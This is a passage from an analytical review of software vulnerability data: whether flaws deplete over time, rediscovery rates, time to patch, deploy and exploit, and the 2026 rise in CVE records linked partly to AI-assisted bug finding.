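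Ozment then looked for actual rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside reporters for 182 flaws, and 14 of these (7.7%) had at least two independent reporters. Three people separately reported one of the 14 between 6 May and 7 July 2004, before Microsoft released the patch on 13 July. The true rate was probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and Microsoft may not have credited every duplicate report.

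A year later, Ozment and Schechter tested for depletion with more accurate dates in *Milk or Wine*. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security and keep a public record of every change to the code. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each by hand to the version that introduced it.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the version released at the start of the study. At least 61% of the lines of code in the final version also dated from then, so the old code's share of the flaws was about proportional to its share of the code. Half of the 87 flaws took more than two and a half years to be discovered.

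Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of how flaws run out, and one fit the data acceptably. They used it to estimate that people had found 68% of the older flaws, which would leave about 40 undiscovered after seven and a half years of searching.

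The decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Two of Rescorla's four releases were about three years old when the data ended, so a similar decline in them could easily have gone undetected. This explains part of the disagreement, but not the results for Windows and Solaris, which had been on the market for almost seven years.

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case. If even its developers could not reduce the supply of vulnerabilities, less careful projects presumably could not either. A decline in OpenBSD therefore shows that projects can deplete their vulnerabilities, but not that they usually do. The study may also have exaggerated the decline, because it counted several secret flaws as one when an outside supplier fixed them in a single update.

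### Longer records and more programs

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and also studied 1,630 flaws in nine years of the web browser Firefox. To date each flaw, they found the release in which programmers had last edited the lines of code that its patch changed. When those lines came from different releases, they ran the analysis of flaw lifetimes using both the latest and the earliest release.

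In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code fell over time, but the number per million lines of new code fluctuated without a clear trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that the programs became safer but today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

The fall in overall density is partly a product of the method. A flaw counts against a release only if someone had found it by 2020, when the study ended. The most recent releases had been public only briefly, so their counts were bound to be low. By the more cautious dating method, a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws went unpatched for more than 7.3 years, so recent releases may contain many that nobody had yet found. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the last few releases. Adding code can also lower the density even if no flaws are removed.

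A broader study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) found similarly mixed results. danakj (2024) quotes the main ones in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a post to a mailing list for developers of the Chromium browser. Flaws lasted about four years on average before a fix, but about two years in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so with an average of four years, developers fix half of the flaws within about 2.8 years. Rescorla's pooled curve, from different data, implies almost the same figure. But both datasets include only flaws that someone eventually found, so they miss any that stay hidden for decades.

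The average lifetime of vulnerabilities rose over the years in Chromium and Linux and stayed roughly level in Firefox. A longer lifetime could be a sign of either deterioration or progress. If programmers stopped adding flaws, all the remaining ones would be old, and the average age at discovery would rise every year. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer flaws and found none.

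Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested the economic prediction that each year's work should yield fewer repairs if flaws become scarcer and harder to fix. They matched code changes to 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache server program. The rate of repairs did not clearly fall in any of them. Mozilla's appeared to drop by 93%, but probably because its developers were moving their work to a different code archive at the time. The Tomcat result is based on very little data, because Neuhaus and Plattner could not match 68 of its 89 recorded flaws to a repair.

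These findings fit the decline in OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter followed only flaws that existed at the start, while Neuhaus and Plattner counted repairs of old and new flaws together. If old flaws run out as quickly as programmers add new ones, the number of repairs stays level. The evidence suggests that patching slowly reduces the flaws in old code, at least in carefully audited programs, but does little to slow the arrival of new ones. Lbath and colleagues still described the depletion of flaws as an open question in November 2026.

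### Fewer reports or fewer searchers

None of these studies measures how hard people were looking for flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each 1,000 hours of searching uncovers 1% of those that remain. If people search for 5,000 hours in a year, they report about 50. If they search for only 2,500 hours the next year, they report about 24. Reports have halved, although about 95% of the flaws are still there. Conversely, if patches have cut the number of flaws to 500 but people now search for 10,000 hours, they still report about 50, and the program appears not to have improved.

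Better tools uncover more vulnerabilities, just as more hours of searching do. A program can therefore have few reported flaws for years and then many in a short time when the tools improve, as happened in 2026, when searchers found many decade-old flaws.

Rescorla could measure the effort spent looking for flaws only by the number found, which was the quantity the analysis was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem. The code added in OpenBSD 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. That release introduced encryption and key-exchange software, which attracts people who look for vulnerabilities, so the higher figure may be due as much to their attention as to the quality of the code.

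Report counts also don't reflect improvements that leave the number of flaws unchanged. During the study period, OpenBSD's developers added protections that made many memory errors harder to exploit. People kept reporting these flaws, but each did less damage.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Published estimates of rediscovery differ by a factor of two or more, mainly because the studies count different things. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used reports made to software developers and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties reported it. Almost all the flaws they included were of high or critical severity.

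| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a private collection of 207 zero-day vulnerabilities gathered over 14 years to measure how often someone else found one and made it public. Herr and colleagues report that RAND's estimate was 5.76% a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

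The difference is greatest over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. RAND's collection was meant to resemble a sophisticated government's arsenal, which would contain more flaws that are hard to find. Companies that pay for reports hear about many easier ones, and several people may be looking in the same place at once.

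Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Criminals who find a flaw do not report it to the developer, and RAND could not see discoveries that other groups kept secret. Developers' records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so the table does not count Heartbleed as a rediscovery.

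Other errors push the estimate up. A report can lead someone else to examine the same code and find the same flaw, so the two discoveries may not be independent. The first version of the study also counted some repeated reports from Google's automated testing system as rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues removed them in the revised version, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

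Under Rescorla's inequality, if the chance of rediscovery is 5.76%, disclosure reduces harm only if private attacks do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones. This threshold falls to about 7 times at 12.7% and about 3.6 times at 21.9%. But RAND's 5.76% rate applies to a single year. If it stayed constant, the chance of rediscovery would reach about 45% after ten years, and the threshold would fall to about 1.2 times. For a flaw that would otherwise stay secret for a decade, the case for disclosure is therefore fairly good even at the lowest estimate, although postponing the harm still has some value.

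Installing patches faster can change the other side of the inequality by reducing the harm from public attacks, and Rescorla accepted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for disclosure. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half and manual updates took 41.

The rediscovery rate also affects how long a researcher should keep a flaw secret while the developer prepares a patch. At RAND's rate, the chance that someone else will publish the flaw first during a 90-day wait is less than 1%. At the Android rate, another party finds about one flaw in five. Governments that keep flaws secret for spying face a similar choice over longer periods. Android had 287 recorded flaws of high or critical severity in 2016. Herr and colleagues calculate that other parties would find 17 of them at a rate of 6%, but 63 at the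 rate they measured.

Overlap between searchers can help estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 50, with ten in common, the first team has found a fifth of the second team's flaws. If the first team has also found a fifth of all the flaws in the program, the program contains about 500. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

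### Removing a whole class at once

Rescorla's argument did not apply to general defences, which have produced some of the best evidence of lasting improvement. Patching individual flaws has not stopped programmers from making the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that memory errors were common in both OpenBSD and Firefox. In Firefox, buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, were about three times as common as any other recorded type. Both programs are written largely in C and C++, which leave it to programmers to prevent such errors.

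Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, describes how a team removed a class of flaw from an old program of a few hundred thousand lines. Every page built its own database queries by joining pieces of text, so text typed by a visitor could become part of the command. The team wrote a single function that kept commands separate from visitors' text, then made every query use it instead of reviewing each query. An automatic check rejected any new code that bypassed the function. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they did not return.

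Gaynor, who works for the AI company Anthropic, gives no detailed record of the project, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence of how much the method helps. Gaynor mainly argues that each reported flaw reveals a gap in programmers' tools, and that a team that fixes the flaw without closing the gap will probably meet the same mistake again. Gaynor acknowledges that an overloaded team will struggle to find time to improve its tools, but thinks it should accept somewhat slower repairs while it does so. By Gaynor's count, general fixes were possible for six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, including the top three.

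Android provides better measurements. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most memory errors automatically. As Google's programmers wrote more of Android in such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Of the 15 proposed defences they grade, only memory-safe languages have strong evidence, which means that the defence has improved security in large-scale use, that a second organisation or several years of results have confirmed the improvement, and that the evidence doesn't come only from the defence's seller. Six other defences have moderate evidence and eight have weak evidence.

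| Defence | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% to below 20% of Android platform vulnerabilities |
| Separating parts of a program | Moderate | Reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 |
| Removing code that outsiders can reach | Moderate | Tailoring an operating system's kernel removed 50–85% of its exposed code |
| Scanning one's own code with AI | Moderate | Three companies released many times more fixes, but nobody knows how many flaws remain |
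| Mathematical proof with AI | Weak | One company proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries cannot crash on inputs of limited size |
| Restricting access to AI models | Weak | No study has measured an effect on misuse |

Lbath and colleagues found no test of any of these defences against attackers who use AI, so the grades describe how well the defences have worked in general.

The evidence on separation is moderate and comes from Site Isolation, a Chrome feature that runs each website in its own process, with its own memory. This makes it much harder for an attacker who controls one site's process to read another site's data. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers reported 94 flaws that let one site get around the barrier between sites, and Site Isolation protects against flaws of that type. Within six months, reports of them fell from nine to two. These numbers are small, so chance or changes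 in the search for flaws could explain part of the fall. Unlike a memory-safe language, separation may leave the original flaw in place, but it limits what an attacker can gain from it.

Memory errors' share of Android flaws can fall even if the number of memory errors does not. For example, if a program's memory errors stayed at 76 while its other flaws rose from 24 to 304, the share would drop from 76% to 20%. The before-and-after comparison also has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the new languages from the effects of other changes in how Google tested Android or searched it for flaws.

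The evidence is also mainly about new code. Switching languages prevents programmers from adding more memory errors, but errors already in the old code stay until someone finds and fixes them or rewrites that code. Safer new code will eventually make the whole program safer if the old code slowly runs out of flaws, as OpenBSD's seems to have done. Otherwise, attackers can keep exploiting flaws in the old code indefinitely.

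Rewriting old code in a safe language would avoid the wait but is hard to do at scale. Lbath and colleagues report that AI systems have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. The first OpenBSD version in Ozment and Schechter's study had about ten million lines, most of which were still in use, unchanged, seven and a half years later.

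## Public records of how fast vulnerabilities are fixed and attacked

Even if a program's flaws never run out, defenders can limit the harm by developing and installing a fix for each one before attackers exploit it. Whether they succeed depends on how long it takes to develop the fix, to install it and to exploit the flaw. Public records include dates for all three, but seldom for the same flaw.

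### The data

Lbath and colleagues collected 503 statements from AI companies, software makers, government agencies and researchers about how AI was changing, or would soon change, software security. From these they derived seven commonly expected consequences, including faster attacks, and compared each with about a decade of records.

| Source | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CVE List of 31 October 2026 | 304,028 records since 2018 | Date of the public record |
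| Zero Day Initiative | Sample of 1,417 from 14,738 advisories since 2016 | Time from report to fix |
| Chrome's public bug tracker | Reports about one browser | Time from report to fix |
| CISA's catalogue | Vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of an attack | Time from record to listing |
| Three public collections of exploit code | Working or demonstration attacks | Time from record to first public exploit |

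None of the sampled Zero Day Initiative advisories credits an AI system. The series therefore measures how quickly software makers fixed flaws reported by people or by uncredited tools while AI systems were adding to their workload.

### Time to fix

The Zero Day Initiative gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days, so Lbath and colleagues conclude that the speed of repair has not noticeably changed.

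These medians all fall just under the deadline, which suggests that the deadline partly determines how fast makers fix flaws. A maker that could fix a flaw in 30 days has little reason to hurry if it has 120, and one that is short of staff may still finish on time by postponing other work. The median could therefore stay steady even if keeping up became much easier or much harder for makers.

In the latest quarter, the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series. That figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so the rise could easily be chance. But the series would also be slow to show a real deterioration, because it dates each case by the release of the fix and leaves out flaws that makers have not fixed yet. A fix released in October after 148 days, for example, was for a flaw reported in May. If makers fell behind on reports they received in the summer of 2026, most of the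 delay would not show up until 2027.

Chrome's developers have become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. Their median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was between 16 and 26 days. These reports may be easier to act on, or they may concern simpler flaws or more serious ones that the developers prioritize.

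*CVE Breadcrumbs* (Garcia, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,285 vulnerabilities from a scan of 24,285 Apache Software Foundation code libraries, which many other programs use. The median time from public disclosure to the first release without the flaw was 117 days. This is close to the Zero Day Initiative's figure, but the delay is more dangerous because anyone can read about the flaw before it is fixed. The Zero Day Initiative measures from a private report, so few people know about the flaw while the maker works on it.

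Apache's yearly median repair time was about 1,500 days in 2007 and almost 1,800 in 2011, but has stayed between roughly 100 and 300 since 2015. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because the medians leave out recent flaws that no release has fixed yet. The slowest repair took 4,339 days, or almost 12 years.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson reported much quicker repairs. They matched 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects to the code changes that fixed them. For 78.8% of the vulnerabilities, developers had written the fix by the day of disclosure. About a quarter of the rest still had no fix 30 days after disclosure. Developers gave priority to serious flaws, fixing 88.1% of high-severity vulnerabilities by disclosure, compared with 58.8% of low-severity ones.

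Li and Paxson measure the time until a developer adds the fix to the project's public code, while Garcia and colleagues measure the time until a release that users can install. Much of the Apache delay may therefore come after the programming is finished, when attackers can already read the fix. More than half of the vulnerabilities Li and Paxson studied had a publicly visible fix over a week before disclosure.

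### Fixes that fail or do damage

A recorded fix date can also be too early because the fix did not work. Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities whose first fix needed a later correction. They found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one code change and set aside 242 whose changes all came within 24 hours, since developers often submit one fix in several pieces. They examined a random sample of 50 of the remaining 440 by hand.

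| Problem with the first fix | Share of the sample | Estimated share of all vulnerabilities | Median time to the next fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left part of the flaw in place | 52% | About 7% | 181.5 days |
| Introduced a new error | 34% | About 5% | 33 days |

Four of the 50 fixes had both problems. If those are counted once, about 11% of all the vulnerabilities had a first fix that was incomplete or harmful. The true share is probably higher, because Li and Paxson could detect a correction only if its description named the vulnerability or the earlier fix. Some recent fixes may also have had problems that nobody had noticed yet.

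Faulty fixes hardly affect the median time to fix, since most fixes work, but they can leave individual flaws open much longer. If a maker takes 100 days to release an incomplete patch and another six months to complete it, attackers have about 280 days instead of 100. During those six months, owners who installed the first patch believe they are safe. Harmful patches also give owners a reason to wait before installing the next one, so testing less in order to release patches sooner could lead owners to install them later.

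### Time to deploy

Records of patch installation are less complete than records of repair, but all the installation records show long delays. In companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite.

Automatic installation speeds up patching. In the study of 8.4 million machines, silent updates halved the number of vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41. If the number had kept halving at those rates, silent updates would have patched 90% of the machines in about 90 days and manual updates in about 136. Companies can need six months or more, which suggests either a slower start or a group of machines that owners neglect for much longer.

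Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that criminals are known to use. Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 affected machines has not fully remediated the flaw. This test is strict, but an intruder may need only one of the ten unpatched machines to get in.

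*Aftershock* traces the delay through a chain of suppliers, following the fixes for 17 Linux kernel flaws to different versions of Android's kernel and then to two models of Google's Pixel phone. The researchers had shown that all 17 flaws were exploitable on Android.

| Destination of the fix | Cases fixed | Median delay | Cases still open | Median delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android kernel versions | 201 | 21.5 days | 196 | At least 146.8 days |
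| Pixel phones | 8 | 181 days | 9 | At least 154 days |

Each case pairs one flaw with one kernel version or phone model. Counting only the fixed cases understates the delay. Adding the kernel cases that are still unfixed, including some on versions that Google no longer maintains, raises the median delay from 21.5 days to at least 71.4. The phone figure comes from only eight cases and also excludes those still unfixed.

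Most of the delay comes after Google's kernel developers have the fix. Each phone runs a dated version of the kernel that receives only selected fixes, so a phone can get regular updates and still miss a fix in a newer version. A kernel version that fixed one flaw was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older, vulnerable version through three software releases, until at least 15 September. In four of the eight fixed cases, the fix arrived only because Google moved the phone to a different kernel version.

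Only 3 of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, and the authors suggest that fixes for unlisted flaws have to wait for routine updates. Publicity seems to speed up fixes, though not by enough. After a suitable kernel release contained the fix, it took a median of 96 more days to reach the phones in three cases involving widely publicised flaws, compared with 161 in the other five. An account of how to exploit one of the publicised flaws on Android was public 62 days before the fixed Pixel software was released.

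A Linux developer would count these months as time to deploy, because the patch already exists, but the phone's owner would reasonably count them as time to fix, because there is no update to install yet. Once the update arrives, any delay by the owner in installing it adds more time.

### Time to exploit

The most alarming figures come from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims. It calculates the mean time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives the values up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones.

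| Period | Mean time from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary, takes the latest value to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities shows no such acceleration. Lbath and colleagues studied the flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. The median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed between 24% and 30% of these flaws on or before the day their CVE record appeared, with no trend. The security company VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure was flat.

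Exploit code has not become public any sooner either. The median time from a vulnerability's record to its first public exploit was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. But attackers don't have to publish their code, so this is weak evidence about how fast they work in private.

### Why the two series disagree

In an earlier analysis of exploited flaws, Google Cloud reported an average of about 9 days between disclosure and patch. The median was zero, because 59% of the patches came out on the day of disclosure. The average was higher partly because of outliers such as a Windows flaw that became public in December 2018 and had no patch until May 2019.

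A few zero-days can pull an average down in the same way. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, three of them zero-days. Each flaw's patch and CVE record come out on the same day. CISA lists the zero-days on that day and each of the others one day after it is first attacked.

| Flaw | First attack, days from patch | CISA listing, days from record |
|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 0 |
| C | −20 | 0 |
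| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 5 |
| G | 5 | 6 |
| H | 6 | 7 |
| I | 8 | 9 |
| J | 12 | 13 |
| **Mean** | **−7** | **4.7** |
| **Median** | **3.5** | **4.5** |

Seven of the ten attacks came after the patch, but the mean time from patch to attack is minus 7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. Without the three zero-days, the mean would be almost 6 days. The listing dates for the same ten flaws resemble CISA's real catalogue, with a median of 4.5 days and 30% of the listings on the day of the record. Both sets of published figures could therefore be accurate.

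The mean also depends on how thoroughly investigators search for earlier attacks. If they found that attacks on flaw A had begun 160 days before the patch instead of 60, the mean would fall to minus 17, even though attackers' behavior had not changed. The median would stay the same.

Listing dates miss this early period because CISA can list a flaw only after it learns of an attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used a flaw in Oracle's business software as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available. The victims did not receive extortion emails until late September. Investigators can later date the attack to August, but the catalogue records only when CISA listed the flaw.

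The starting dates differ too, but this tends to make the catalogue's times shorter. Mandiant counts from the patch, which usually comes before the CVE record. Li and Paxson found that entries in the US government's vulnerability database, which draws on the CVE list, appeared a median of 27 days after the flaw was first mentioned publicly. Their data end in 2016, so the delay may have changed. If it is still close to that long, many attacks that seem to come within days of disclosure actually come weeks after it.

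Mandiant's cases also contain far more zero-days than my invented ten would suggest.

*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 exploited flaws from 2023, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days, meaning they were attacked before a patch was available. The median time from patch to attack must therefore be negative, but Mandiant's mean for that year was 5 days because a minority of flaws were attacked long after they were patched. If the zero-day attacks began an average of 10 days before the patch, and the mean covers all 138 flaws, attacks on the other 41 began an average of about 40 days after the patch.

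Zero-days had already made up 61% to 62% of the cases in earlier years, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, so attacks before the patch had been the majority in Mandiant's data for years before the mean changed sign in 2024. The mean could have fallen because zero-days became a larger share, because attacks on them began earlier, or because the slow attacks on patched flaws sped up. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* cites both the larger share and faster attacks on patched flaws as reasons for the drop in 2023, so at least some of the acceleration was probably real.

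Recent years also look faster because the slower attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. Suppose attackers first exploit four flaws 5, 10, 30 and 200 days after their patches. The mean is about 61 days, but an analyst who calculates it three months after the patches would count only the first three attacks and get 15 days. Mandiant published its estimate for 2025 in March 2026, too early to include any flaw from December 2025 that attackers first exploited in June 2026.

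Lbath and colleagues avoid this bias by giving every flaw at least 104 days of follow-up and counting only listings within 90 days of the record. As a result, their series leaves out slower attacks and ends with records from mid-July 2026.

### Who is ahead

For as long as these records run, attackers have exploited flaws faster than most owners have patched them. CISA typically lists an exploited flaw within 5 days of the flaw's record being published, while even silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the machines. If the patch and the record come out together, and the same share of the remaining machines updates each day, about 88% of machines are still vulnerable on day 5. There is no sign in the catalogue that attackers' lead grew between 2022 and mid-2026.

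Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady medians. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale, or may use it in ways that the catalogues miss. We cannot tell from the records which explanation is right, so the steady medians could mean that defenders have kept pace with stronger attackers or that they have not yet had to face them.

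Little of Mandiant's decline can be due to AI. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, although attackers have used them in several confirmed incidents. In controlled tests, AI systems have built exploits from public patches within hours, so attackers could have become faster than the catalogue suggests.

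Time to exploit also covers only the flaws that somebody attacked. If AI let attackers exploit twice as many flaws at the same speed, the harm could double while the median time to exploit stayed at 2 to 5 days. Counts of exploited zero-days provide a partial check. Charrier and colleagues recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen since 2021. So, as far as anyone had detected, attackers were not using many more zero-days by the end of 2025.

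Detection is uneven, however. Many of the routers and security appliances at the edge of company networks cannot run software that detects intruders, and Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues attribute this partly to better defences, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the recorded count too.

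The attack data also end before the busiest months of 2026. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

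## The 2026 surge in reported vulnerabilities and the backlog of fixes

In 2026, finding software vulnerabilities suddenly became much easier, and the people who repair software had to handle the resulting reports. The year is a natural experiment in how faster discovery affects repair, but a rough one, because organisations also began cataloguing flaws they had previously left out, many newcomers took up bug hunting, and AI helped some programmers write fixes.

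### More reports, and more severe ones

Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The count rose for every class of vulnerability, and about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue records published more of them. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the same catalogue to the end of November, with slightly different totals.

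| Month of 2026 | CVE records | Rated critical or high | No rating yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | 167 |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | 211 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 392 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 1,360 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 866 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 1,493 |

The share of records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Lbath and colleagues found the same rise when comparing records from the same issuers and for the same types of flaw, which suggests that it didn't come from a shift towards issuers that rate flaws more harshly. Part of the rise continues an older trend. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, then jumped to 57%.

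Between July and October 2026, the monthly number of newly reported severe flaws that were at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level. Most of that increase followed the general rise in reports, but old flaws' share of the total also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. These figures describe only some software, because Lbath and colleagues could date most of the flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of those in other software.

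### How much of the rise is due to AI

Only 2,290 of the records from the first ten months of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. These records made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of the total in each quarter. The true share found with AI must be higher, because 57% of the year's records name no finder, and the rest usually credit a person without mentioning the tool.

Credits to a single company are rarer still. In the spring, VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, found 40 records that credited researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. By 9 November its count was 442, about 0.5% of the year's records, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck still believes that searching with AI accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing", a claim that can't be tested from the records.

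Much of the rise in early 2026 came from changes in record-keeping. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared January to April with the same months of 2025. GitHub's count rose from 785 records to 4,313, largely because it was assigning CVE numbers to flaws already listed in its own database. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other issuer has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they added about 4,340 records. By Epoch AI's counts, the total from all issuers rose by about 4,320 between the same two periods, so the combined total from the other issuers barely changed. Gamblin concluded in May that "this is not a vulnerability explosion" and expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had worked through its old entries.

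Bookkeeping explains much less of the rise between April and October, when the monthly count tripled. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the year's increase, including Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome and the Linux kernel, which mainly record flaws in their own software. Records that makers issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, after never rising more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and programmes that pay for reports, rose only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

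The 2026 records also credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 in the same part of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. AI may be letting beginners find real flaws, or the publicity may have drawn in people who would have found some without AI. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase and that greater interest may explain some too. The older studies of OpenBSD and Firefox had the same difficulty separating the two.

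### What the forecasters expected

FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, forecasts the number of CVE records each year. In February 2026 its median estimate for the year was 59,427, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673. The range extends much further above the median than below because the model allows for sudden jumps like the one in 2017 and 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* reported FIRST's advice to prepare for the median but have a plan for a much busier year.

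Through April, the median forecast looked very accurate. Gamblin counted 20,293 records in the first four months, or about 61,000 a year at that pace. Gamblin reported that records were running 46% above the forecast, but that figure relies on a monthly series that adds up to only 43,757 for the year, which Gamblin also attributes to FIRST. Gamblin then fitted a new model to the data through April. It projected 65,632 records for the year, on the stated assumption that the current pattern of publication would continue.

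The actual total passed that figure in September. The new model had projected 5,784 records for October, about a third of the actual number. By the end of November the total was 106,057. At November's daily rate, it will pass the top of FIRST's range around 20 December and end the year near 124,000.

Four more months of data made the point forecast only slightly better, because nearly all of those data came from before the surge. A model that extrapolates past counts cannot account for a new way of finding flaws, although there was some warning, since AI systems had been finding vulnerabilities in real programs since 2024. FIRST's wide range was far more useful than either point forecast. A well-made 90% range should miss about one year in ten, so this miss alone does not discredit it. The forecast errors hurt teams that planned around a single number. Gamblin advised them to expect 5,800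 to 6,200 records a month for the rest of 2026, and by November they were getting almost three times as many.

### Repair depends on how the report arrives

Counts of CVE records give little information about unfixed flaws, so Lbath and colleagues collected figures from programmes that publish both how many flaws they reported and how many of those the software's developers fixed.

| Programme | How reports reach developers | Reported | Fixed | Share |
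|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's own process | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–21 | Selected reports from outside | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports from outside | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports from outside | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
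| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz is Google's automated testing service for open-source projects, and syzbot does similar work on the Linux kernel. Project Zero is a team of human researchers at Google, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent. The security firm Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet. XBOW is an AI agent that submits its findings through HackerOne, a marketplace for vulnerability reports.

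The shares are not directly comparable. Developers had up to three years to fix the flaws in Project Zero's reports before they were counted, whereas Anthropic's total for 2 November includes flaws that its models found on 31 October. The selected reports also tend to be more serious and better documented, and Li and Paxson found that developers fix serious flaws first.

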